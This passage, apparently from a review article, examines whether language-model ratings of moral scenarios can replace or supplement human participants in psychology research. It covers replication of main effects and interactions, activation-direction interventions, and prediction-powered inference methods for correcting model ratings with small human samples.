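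The human change of -0.01 has a 95% interval from -0.50 to 0.48, which by itself only just excludes Llama's increase. The larger sample of 742 people gives stronger evidence that people and the models differ. Its published averages imply a change of about -0.08 in ratings of helpful motives, while the models' ratings for that version of the story rose by roughly 1.5 to 3.4 points.

Recalibrating with a straight-line correction can't fix this, because it multiplies every difference in a model's ratings by the same number. GPT-4o's increase of 2.60 would disappear only if that number were zero, which would also make all its other ratings of helpful motives identical.

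A researcher with only the models' answers would probably conclude that people admire whistleblowers partly for their kindness. The human answers suggest that people admire them for doing their duty but are also somewhat suspicious of them.

Wu and Dreher also estimated how strongly each motive is linked to the character rating when the other motives are held constant. Among people, one extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most models, the difference ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The link was significantly weaker than in people for four of the five models.

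This result is less secure than the one about helpful motives. The raters judged motives and character in the same response, so the coefficients can't show that anyone inferred a motive first and then based a verdict on it. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can distort such estimates. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum to all three duty statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings didn't vary at all in two of the four versions. When the researchers cut the models' samples to the size of the human ones, the weaker link was still significant in over 99% of draws for DeepSeek-V3 but in only 59% for GPT-4o. They had not preregistered any of the analyses, and all the results come from a single story.

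The supplement contains a useful warning about another measure of similarity, Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σhm / √(Σh² × Σm²)

Here h and m are the human and model averages, as in Pearson's r, but without subtracting the overall averages first. Over all 20 averages (four versions and five kinds of rating), the models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 against the smaller sample. A program that answered 3.5 to everything would score 0.964, so scores this high don't show that the models match people's ratings well.

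It is unclear why the models rate a whistleblower as so kind. Wu and Dreher mention training, how the models read the prompt and how they use the scale as possible causes. A halo effect, where a rater who thinks well of someone in one respect rates them well in others, could also explain it. A study of grammar and prices provides some evidence that moral goodness spreads to other ratings.

### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

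Cho and colleagues put grammatical mistakes into sentences about both good and bad acts, so that morality and grammar would be unrelated across their 68 test sentences. One group of people rated how moral the acts were, another rated how grammatical the sentences were, and the two sets of averages correlated at only 0.05. In a second test, the researchers added an object with a known price to each act, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist as the narrator donates a kidney, and asked models for the economic value.

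The table gives correlations for some of the models. If a model kept the three kinds of value apart, the third and fifth columns of figures would be close to zero.

| Model | Moral ratings and people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and retail prices | Price ratings and people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
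| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The open models at the top of the table predicted people's moral ratings very well, but their grammar ratings partly depended on how moral the described act was. On a scale from -10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of two grammatically correct sentences, giving -3.77 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Grammatical mistakes, however, hardly affected the models' moral ratings.

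GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept grammar and morality apart but still rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good deeds. The price result is weaker evidence of a difference from people, because the models' ratings were compared with shop prices and not with people's estimates. People might also value an object more when it is mentioned beside a good deed such as donating a kidney. The prompt asked for a rating of each sentence, so a model may sometimes have rated the deed instead of the object, such as a watch.

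The study also looked inside some of the open models, using a method related to the one Schramowski and colleagues applied to BERT. Cho and colleagues averaged the model's activations (the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside it) for 48 sentences about good acts and for 48 about bad acts, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, d, and a new sentence's moral score is its position along it:

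score = a · d

where a is the sentence's activations and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

To check that the direction tracked morality, the researchers computed scores for the 464 scenarios from the 2023 study. The scores correlated significantly with the human means but not with unrelated qualities, such as people's ratings of the size of animals. This is a reasonable check, but a direction for "good" in a much broader sense might pass it too, because most of the scenarios that people rated as wrong are also unpleasant to read. The researchers did report extra tests suggesting that pleasantness doesn't explain the overlap with price.

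They then reversed each sentence's position along the direction while the model was working:

a′ = a − 2(a · d)d, with d scaled to length 1

In Qwen 2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation with people's moral ratings of the 464 scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. The same intervention improved the model's grammar ratings and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral information had been interfering with both tasks. Because the moral correlation was still 0.68, the model must have had other ways of telling good acts from bad ones, and this direction can't be the whole basis of its moral ratings.

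### Which features move the verdict?

Researchers can also study the reasons behind verdicts by checking which features of a story change them. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these, 144 are about whether someone caused an outcome, and 62 are about whether an act is morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, and two experts labelled the stories' features.

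In one moral story, a teenager is about to set off an explosive charge by accident, and the only way to save a crowd is to kill him by dropping a heavy block on his head. The labels record that his death is a means and not a side effect, that killing him takes personal force, and that he would have died anyway. The effect of a feature is then

effect = average share of yes answers with the feature − average share without it

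The researchers also sorted the stories into yes, no and ambiguous, counting a story as ambiguous if 40% to 60% of people said yes. GPT-4's answers matched people's on 42% of the moral stories, more than any other model's, while the much older GPT-2 matched on 27%. Text-davinci-003, the model with the correlation of 0.95, matched on only 20%. None of these scores is impressive, since 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous and a program that labelled every story ambiguous would have scored 47%.

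The models' verdicts also depended on different features from people's. People were more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this pattern. People were less willing to permit harm that took personal force, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed the same effect. People were more willing to permit harm when the act also saved the person doing it, whereas text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave more permissive verdicts when it saved only others.

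With 62 stories from four papers, some features will tend to occur together, so a difference that seems to come from personal force could come from another feature of those stories. People and models judged identical texts, so this overlap can't account for the contrast between them, but it does make it uncertain whether personal force is the feature behind that contrast.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B. The models are old now, but three of the experiments show clearly how a correlation can fail to capture what a study was designed to test.

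One example concerns rules, where someone can break the wording, the purpose or both. Breaching the purpose raised people's ratings of whether the rule was broken by 2.02 points if the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 points if it was bad. This difference disappeared once the analysis included how bad each participant thought the conduct was, which suggests that disapproval caused it. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 and showed the same difference, but its ratings of how bad the conduct was did not account for it. Only Gemini Pro showed the full human pattern, although its ratings correlated with people's at just 0.62. It also gave fewer valid answers than GPT-4, so the analysis may have missed a difference that remained after accounting for disapproval.

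In another experiment, participants judge who caused an event. Billy and Suzy both walk into a room at nine, although their boss has told Billy to stay away, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needs two people to trigger it, participants see Billy as more of a cause when he has broken a rule than when he hasn't. If one person is enough, breaking a rule makes him seem *less* of a cause. According to one theory, the effect reverses because people imagine Billy obeying and notice that the detector would have gone off anyway.

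GPT-4 had the best correlation with people, 0.68, but it blamed the rule-breaker more in both cases. A researcher who used it as a participant would have found evidence against the theory. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed the reversal, although their correlations were -0.01 and 0.40. However, their drops in blame when one person was enough were so small that they could be due to chance.

The experiment on consent gave the clearest conflict between the models and people. Participants read about people who agreed to something, such as a medical procedure, after careful thought, without bothering to think, or without being able to think it through. In the original study, participants rated consent as slightly more valid when people could have thought but didn't (6.38 out of 7) than when they had thought carefully (5.98). This suggested that participants thought valid consent required only the ability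 to reflect. The models gave lower ratings when people hadn't used that ability. Those ratings fit the usual view among philosophers and lawyers and are arguably more sensible, but they support the hypothesis that the human data had counted against.

Almeida and colleagues chose the experiments partly for their importance and their ability to distinguish between hypotheses, so the set isn't a random sample of moral psychology studies.

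### Main effects and interactions

The reversal in the motion detector story is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other. If rule-breaking raises the blame rating by x points when two people are needed and by y when one is enough, the main effect of rule-breaking is (x + y)/2 and the interaction is x − y. A model that has learned only which things people dislike can often predict main effects correctly. Interactions are harder to predict, and they are the results that support or undermine many theories.

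The largest test of both is Cui, Li and Zhou's *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024). They had GPT-4 answer as the participants in 154 scenario experiments from five psychology and management journals, with samples 1.5 times the original size. An effect counted as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the original direction.

| | Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original studies | 417 | 83 |
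| Replicated by GPT-4 | 76% | 47% |
| Same direction, significant or not | 81% | 62% |
| Replications expected with random directions | about 43% | about 33% |

The last row is a rough baseline for guessing. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 86% of main effects and 66% of interactions, and half of those would have the right direction by chance. By that standard, its 47% for interactions is only a little better than guessing.

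The version published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025 covers 156 experiments. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, this version adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and the three models replicated 73% to 81% of main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that they replicated 46% to 63% of interactions.

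Some of the gap arises because interactions replicate less often than main effects even with new human participants. Detecting them takes larger samples, and some of the published ones were probably flukes. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) gives the same explanation for a wider gap in media research, where simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. A fair test would repeat the same interactions with new people and compare their replication rate with the models' rate.

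In the 2024 analysis, main effects with ethical or moral variables were less likely to replicate than other effects, with about 0.54 times the odds. Cui and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training makes models give cautious answers. They also found that 72% of the main effects that were not significant in people were significant in GPT-4. This matters because some theories predict that a factor makes no difference. The whistleblower study has such a case, in which a change of about zero in people was a large increase in every model.

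A rule can fit moral judgments very well overall without being the rule that produced them. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, first for people described by one act and then for people described by two. Adding the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the two-act people, but this fit doesn't by itself show that the models simply add.

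The models don't quite judge a person by the sum of their virtues and wrongs. Every model ranked someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. The average gap was 35 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. When 25 people judged five such pairs, they were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person in each pair. Unlike the models, people in older studies gave the most weight to the worst deed when judging a mixture of good and bad deeds.

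### Prediction without shared reasons

A model might predict people's moral ratings without judging as people do, just as an experienced waiter can guess what the regulars will order without sharing their tastes. That possibility doesn't matter to someone who needs only the average rating of ordinary acts. The 0.95 correlation shows that the model predicts these averages well, and that person can use the predictions without knowing how the model makes them.

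A model that matches people's ratings on one set of scenarios may not match them on another. In the example of intention and damage, the model that ignores intention has a correlation of 0.95 only because the two features usually occur together. If a researcher writes scenarios in which they tend to occur separately, so that ρ is -0.5, the correlation falls to 0.50. The researcher could not have predicted this drop from the first correlation alone. The same could happen with Dr Bauer. Nobody has tested a version of the story that hints at an old grudge against Dr Schmitt. People would presumably think less of Dr Bauer's character in that version, but a model whose character ratings hardly depend on hostility might not lower its rating.

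The reply also doesn't help a researcher whose theory is about motives, because that researcher needs to predict the motive ratings too, and the models predicted them badly. Averaged over the whole design, they rated helpful motives 1.13 points too high and hostile ones 1.07 points too low on a six-point scale. We can recognise this error without assuming anything about what goes on inside a model.

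Asking a model to explain its verdict is a poor substitute for such tests, because the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too, so psychologists vary one feature of a scenario at a time and check whether the verdict changes.

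## When can model ratings stand in for human ones?

A psychologist who studies motives or interactions can't rely on a model that predicts only moral ratings. But many studies need something simpler, such as a list of acts that people find about equally bad.

Dillion and colleagues think language models will probably never fully replace human participants, but they propose three uses for them. Researchers could try out dozens of half-formed hypotheses on a model before deciding which to test on people. They could also pilot new questions, such as by checking that questions meant to measure the same thing get consistent answers. After a study with people, they could repeat it on a model as an extra check. Dillion and colleagues think the model's answers should change a researcher's prior beliefs only slightly.

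Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, find these uses plausible but argue that none of them replaces human participants. Thinking up hypotheses never required participants. Using a model for a final check assumes that the main study was done on people. Piloting does use participants, but partly to find out which questions confuse them, and a model that reads unusually well is a poor guide to that. Many sources of information can justify small changes in belief without counting as experimental data.

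They also consider a future model so accurate that researchers trust it without checking. They object that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training data come from a fixed period in the past.

Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use models as participants. They accept using models for brainstorming, pilot testing and well-validated single steps of data annotation, but they want every new use checked against human answers.

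### If people must check every use, what does the model save?

That last demand leads to a dilemma, which Schröder and colleagues credit to Harding and colleagues. Even if a model matched people almost everywhere, a researcher could only be sure that it did so in a new case by asking people, and then the model's answers would be unnecessary. In Harding and colleagues' example, a model gives a surprising rating to a new scenario. People might agree with the rating, or the model might have reacted to some odd detail of the text, and the researcher would need human ratings to find out which.

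Many researchers check a model on some scenarios and then trust it on similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation and explain why a good match isn't enough. The scenarios used for the check must not have been in the training data, or the model will look better than it is. The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researcher is studying. GPT-3.5 rated the soldiers' acts in the 2023 data 1.2 points too harshly on average. A researcher who used its ratings to compare soldiers with civilians could therefore find a difference that comes only from the model's errors, even though its ratings have a 0.95 correlation with people's.

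Even small errors in a model's labels can make statistical results very unreliable. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using its labels produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A check on some scenarios carries over to the rest if the researcher first fixes the full list and then randomly draws the ones for people to rate. Suppose the list combines 37 behaviours with 15 situations, as Strimling and colleagues' did, which gives 555 scenarios. If people rated a random 60 of them, the model's average error on those 60 would be a fair estimate of its average error on the other 495, with a margin of error that the researcher can calculate. The estimate would not apply to scenarios outside the list. According to Hullman and colleagues, this method works even if the model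 has memorised some of the scenarios, because a random sample includes them in roughly the same proportion as the full list.

A model may therefore still save something despite the dilemma, but it may not save much money, because simple online ratings are cheap. Trott assumed a wage of $12 an hour in his cost estimates. At that rate, if each rating takes ten seconds, 30 ratings for each of the 464 scenarios would cost about $460 before the recruitment site's fees. A model is more useful when there are tens of thousands of scenarios or when the raters are scarce experts.

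### How a small human sample corrects the model

Researchers can use the human sample to correct the model's ratings as well as to check them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for this that needs no assumptions about how the model works. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to studies that combine human participants with simulated ones.

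Suppose a researcher wants to know how people rate a certain kind of act on average and has a large pool of scenarios describing such acts. The method has four steps:

1. Draw n scenarios from the pool at random and have people rate them.
2. Have the model rate the same n scenarios and also the N others.
3. On the n scenarios, subtract the model's rating from the human rating and average the differences.
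4. Add that average difference to the model's average rating of the N others.

As a formula, with h for a human rating and m for a model rating:

corrected average = (average of m over the N others) + (average of h − m over the n sampled)

If the model rates every act two points too low, the first term is two points too low and the second is two points higher, so the errors cancel. This also works when the model rates some acts far too low and others slightly too high, because a random sample has, on average, the same mean error as the pool. The mean error in any one sample can still differ from the pool's, so the estimate is right on average but not every time. The method also accounts for changes in moral opinion, since the human ratings are new.

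Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee precision. The variance of the corrected average is

(variance of m) / N + (variance of h − m) / n

and the second term can be large if the model exaggerates. On the reworded sentences from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.5 and people's had one of 1.3, with a correlation of 0.53. The variance of h − m is then about 9.1, compared with 1.7 for the human ratings alone. A researcher who used this correction would need more than five times as many human-rated sentences as one who ignored the model.

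*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem with a weight, λ, that sets how much the model counts:

corrected average = (average of h over the n) + λ × [(average of m over the N) − (average of m over the n)]

The two averages in square brackets estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average, and multiplying it by any fixed λ adds no bias. If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, the model drops out. The best value is

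λ = r × (standard deviation of h / standard deviation of m) / (1 + n/N)

where r is the correlation between h and m. With that weight, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − r² × N/(n + N). If N is much larger than n, this is close to 1 − r². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the model reduces the number of human-rated cases needed by a share of about r².

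### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 1,100 scenarios about soldiers, and people's true average rating for such acts is 0. The standard deviation is 2.2 for the human means and 2.8 for the model's ratings, and the two correlate at 0.95. Many people rate each of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, and the model rates all 1,100.

By chance, the 100 scenarios are somewhat kinder than the other 1,000. The model's average rating is -0.80 for the 100 and -1.20 for the others. People's average rating for the 100 is 0.30.

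The simple correction adds the average difference, 0.30 − (−0.80) = 1.10, to −1.20, which gives −0.10. For the weighted version, λ is 0.95 × (2.2/2.8) / 1.1, or 0.68. Based on the model's averages, the sample appears to be skewed upward by 0.40 points on the model's scale, so the corrected average is 0.30 − 0.68 × 0.40, or 0.03.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings of the 1,000 alone | -1.20 | 0.09 |
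| Human ratings of the 100 alone | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Simple correction | -0.10 | 0.13 |
| Weighted correction | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The model alone looks as precise as the weighted correction, but its estimate is 1.2 points off, and more model ratings wouldn't reduce that error. Without a model, people would have to rate about 557 scenarios instead of 100 to get a standard error of 0.09.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study. If n* is the number of human-rated cases that would be enough without a model, and the model rates N cases in total, people need to rate

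n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

of them. The table applies the formula to a study that would otherwise need 200 human-rated cases.

| Correlation (r) | Human-rated cases if the model rates 2,000 | Minimum, however many the model rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 20 |

The savings are small until the correlation is high. The lowest numbers in the table are risky to rely on, because 22 cases give little basis for estimating λ or noticing a rare but large error. The researcher needs an estimate of r before the study starts, usually from a pilot, and if that estimate is too high, the human sample will be too small.

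Kim also shows how to divide the human ratings between topics. In an example with 500 cases on which the model predicts people well (r² = 0.8) and 500 on which it predicts them badly (r² = 0.3), the cheapest design has people rate 33 of the first group and 61 of the second. For moral scenarios, people would rate more of the acts whose ratings models tend to get wrong, such as those about war.

### Which correlation counts

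With a correlation of 0.95, the saving would be 90%, but only for the average over many scenarios, and only if each human value is itself an average over many raters. A researcher who wants one overall average would usually do better to have a single person rate each scenario and to cover more scenarios. One person's ratings are noisier, so the correlation falls to about 0.78 (if individual ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of 1.5) and the saving to 62%.

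Model ratings do almost nothing to reduce the number of participants needed to estimate the average rating of one particular act. The sampled units are now people, and a model that gives the act the same rating for everyone can't predict who will rate it higher, so its correlation with the individual ratings is zero. Including each person's gender in the prompt would hardly help. If gender explains only 1% of the variance, as in the earlier example of men and women, even a perfect prediction of both groups' averages would reduce the number of participants needed by only 1%.

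### Choosing scenarios and hypotheses

Model ratings are safest to use for choosing study material, because people will rate that material later anyway. Suppose a researcher has 500 candidate acts and needs 40 that people rate within half a point of -2. If the model's recalibrated ratings are typically off by 0.7 points, as GPT-3.5's were, roughly half of the acts it rates at -2 will qualify. People would then need to rate about 80 acts instead of 500. The model will also exclude some suitable acts, but this matters only if they are all of one kind, such as acts of disloyalty.

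Choosing which hypotheses to test is harder. In Cui and colleagues' 2024 analysis, GPT-4 replicated 76% of the main effects that were significant in people, but it also produced significant results for 72% of those that were not. Suppose 20 out of 100 ideas for an experiment are true. At those rates, GPT-4 would support about 15 of the true ideas and 58 of the false ones. Only 21% of the supported ideas would be true, compared with 20% of the original list, so the screening would achieve almost nothing. This calculation slightly understates GPT-4's accuracy, since some of the human studies probably missed real effects.

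Ranking ideas by the size of the predicted effect looks more promising. Hullman and colleagues describe a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated with the real effects at about 0.85, although the predictions were too large on average. A ranking is least reliable for small effects, which are common in psychology. In another study they describe, simulated participants gave the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller ones.

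### Filling in norms

Norms are published average ratings that other researchers use to select or match their materials, so a wrong value can affect many later studies. The correction for an overall average doesn't help here, because each scenario needs its own average rating.

Trott tested two ways of combining a model's rating of an item with ratings from a few people. He called them "centaur" methods (unrelated to the Centaur model). The first averages the model's rating with the human mean, so the model always has half the weight. The second counts the model as one more participant.

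On ratings of how concrete words are, both methods beat the human ratings alone when there were fewer than six people. With more people, the first method did worse, because half the weight was too much to give the model. The same happened at about four people on ratings of how closely two uses of a word are related. On ratings of how positive or negative words are, where it took 11 people to beat GPT-4, both methods did better than the human ratings alone throughout.

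These results fit a simple rule. If a model's rating is as accurate as the average of K people's, and its errors are independent of the human sampling error, the best pooled rating for k human raters is

(k × human mean + K × model rating) / (k + K)

Trott's second method assumes that K is 1, and his first assumes that K equals k. For the 464 moral scenarios, GPT-3.5's recalibrated ratings were about as accurate as the average of five people's ratings. If ten people give an act -2.0 on average and the model gives it -2.9, counting the model as five people makes the pooled rating -2.3, which for a typical scenario should be about as accurate as 15 people's average. The same weighting quantifies the "small adjustment" that Dillion and colleagues recommend. The model's rating matters when pooled with ten people's ratings but hardly at all when pooled with 200.

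Unlike the corrected average, a pooled rating is biased wherever the model is. If the model is three points too harsh on a soldier who wounds a fleeing enemy, a third of that error remains in the pooled rating. Anyone who publishes such norms should therefore mark which values contain model ratings and keep the human ratings separate.

### Estimating an effect

If a study's conclusion depends on the ratings, replacing human ratings with a model's is hard to defend, and using human data to correct the model's ratings is better. In the best test on moral judgments, as Hullman and colleagues recount, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 decisions predicted by a model to estimate which factors influence the choices. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%.

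By the variance formula, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between predicted and actual decisions. That is unsurprising when the model must predict what individuals decide. Better models should help, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any model could do.

The relevant correlation also depends on the design. If different people see each version of a scenario, it is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual answers within each group, as Chen and colleagues show. If the researcher compares two versions of each scenario, it is the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in rating. In the paper on context sensitivity, the rank correlations between models' shifts and people's shifts ran from 0.09 to 0.61. If we treat these as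 ordinary correlations, the saving would be between 1% and 37%. A model that ranks acts almost perfectly could still be near the bottom of that range.

Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who has enough human data to estimate the model's bias well may already be able to answer the question with those data. For a gain of 13%, many researchers would reasonably decide that recruiting a few more people is simpler. The correction is more useful in fields such as health research, where precision matters and participants are expensive.

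### Scoring AI systems against "human morality"

The stakes are highest when ratings decide whether an AI system counts as morally sound. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts. In 52 papers (75%), researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 papers (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match the reference. In 33 papers, researchers asked the model to justify its verdicts, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis for them.

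Snoswell and colleagues argue that predicting human verdicts is the wrong target. Reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so no single answer can serve as the truth. Combining people's answers can also produce contradictory results. Suppose three people agree that an act is wrong only if it did harm and harm was intended. One thinks both are true, another thinks there was harm but no intent, and the third thinks there was intent but no harm. Most of them believe the act did harm, and most believe harm was intended, but most deny that the act was wrong.

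They would rather ask whether a system's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. They also want tests in which the system has to notice the moral issue itself. Nearly all the evaluations they surveyed used scenarios that already point it out.

*Discerning What Matters*, whose five authors include the three who wrote the survey, supports that last demand. In the study, 590 people compared answers that six models and members of the public had given to 12 published vignettes. The models matched or beat the public on all five skills tested, such as weighing the relevant features, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each vignette. But several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features in new scenarios that buried them among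 irrelevant details.

Comparing a model's ratings with people's is still useful. Snoswell and colleagues allow that extreme cases may have a right answer, and the comparison is an easy way to catch a system that gets one wrong, such as by approving of kicking a dog in the head. Failing this kind of test is strong evidence against a system, even though passing it shows little. It is also hard to decide which verdicts are "reasonable" without asking people at some point. *Discerning What Matters*, for example, scored moral skill using people's preferences between pairs of answers. And a system that works among people needs to predict what they will object to, whether or not they are right.

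This reply justifies a minimum test but not ranking systems by how closely they match the average, because on contested questions a system can lose points for a defensible minority view. Current models also do so well on obvious cases that small differences between their scores mean little.

Using another model as the judge in place of human raters makes the problem worse, because different models make some of the same errors, as Strimling and colleagues found, and a system would get credit for sharing the judge's mistakes. High overall agreement between a judge and people can also hide poor agreement on particular aspects. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement) across 21 aspects. Kim therefore recommends keeping a random sample of human ratings in the final score and using the model's ratings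 only to make that score more precise.

### A checklist by use

For every use, Schröder and colleagues recommend varying the prompt, trying more than one model, and recording the exact prompts, model version and settings. Researchers should also report how they checked for leakage. The human data they need depend on the use.

| Use | Human data to collect | Check before relying on the model |
|---|---|---|
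| Choosing scenarios | Ratings of every scenario on the shortlist | The model has not excluded a whole type of act |
| Filling in norms | Ratings of a random sample from the full list, including every topic | The error in scale points is acceptable on each topic, and the published norms mark which values use the model |
| Estimating an effect | New answers from a random sample in every condition | The model predicts the differences being studied, and the analysis corrects for its bias |
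| Scoring AI systems | Ratings from the people whose standards matter, with the spread as well as the mean | Contested cases have a range of acceptable answers, and people score a random sample themselves |
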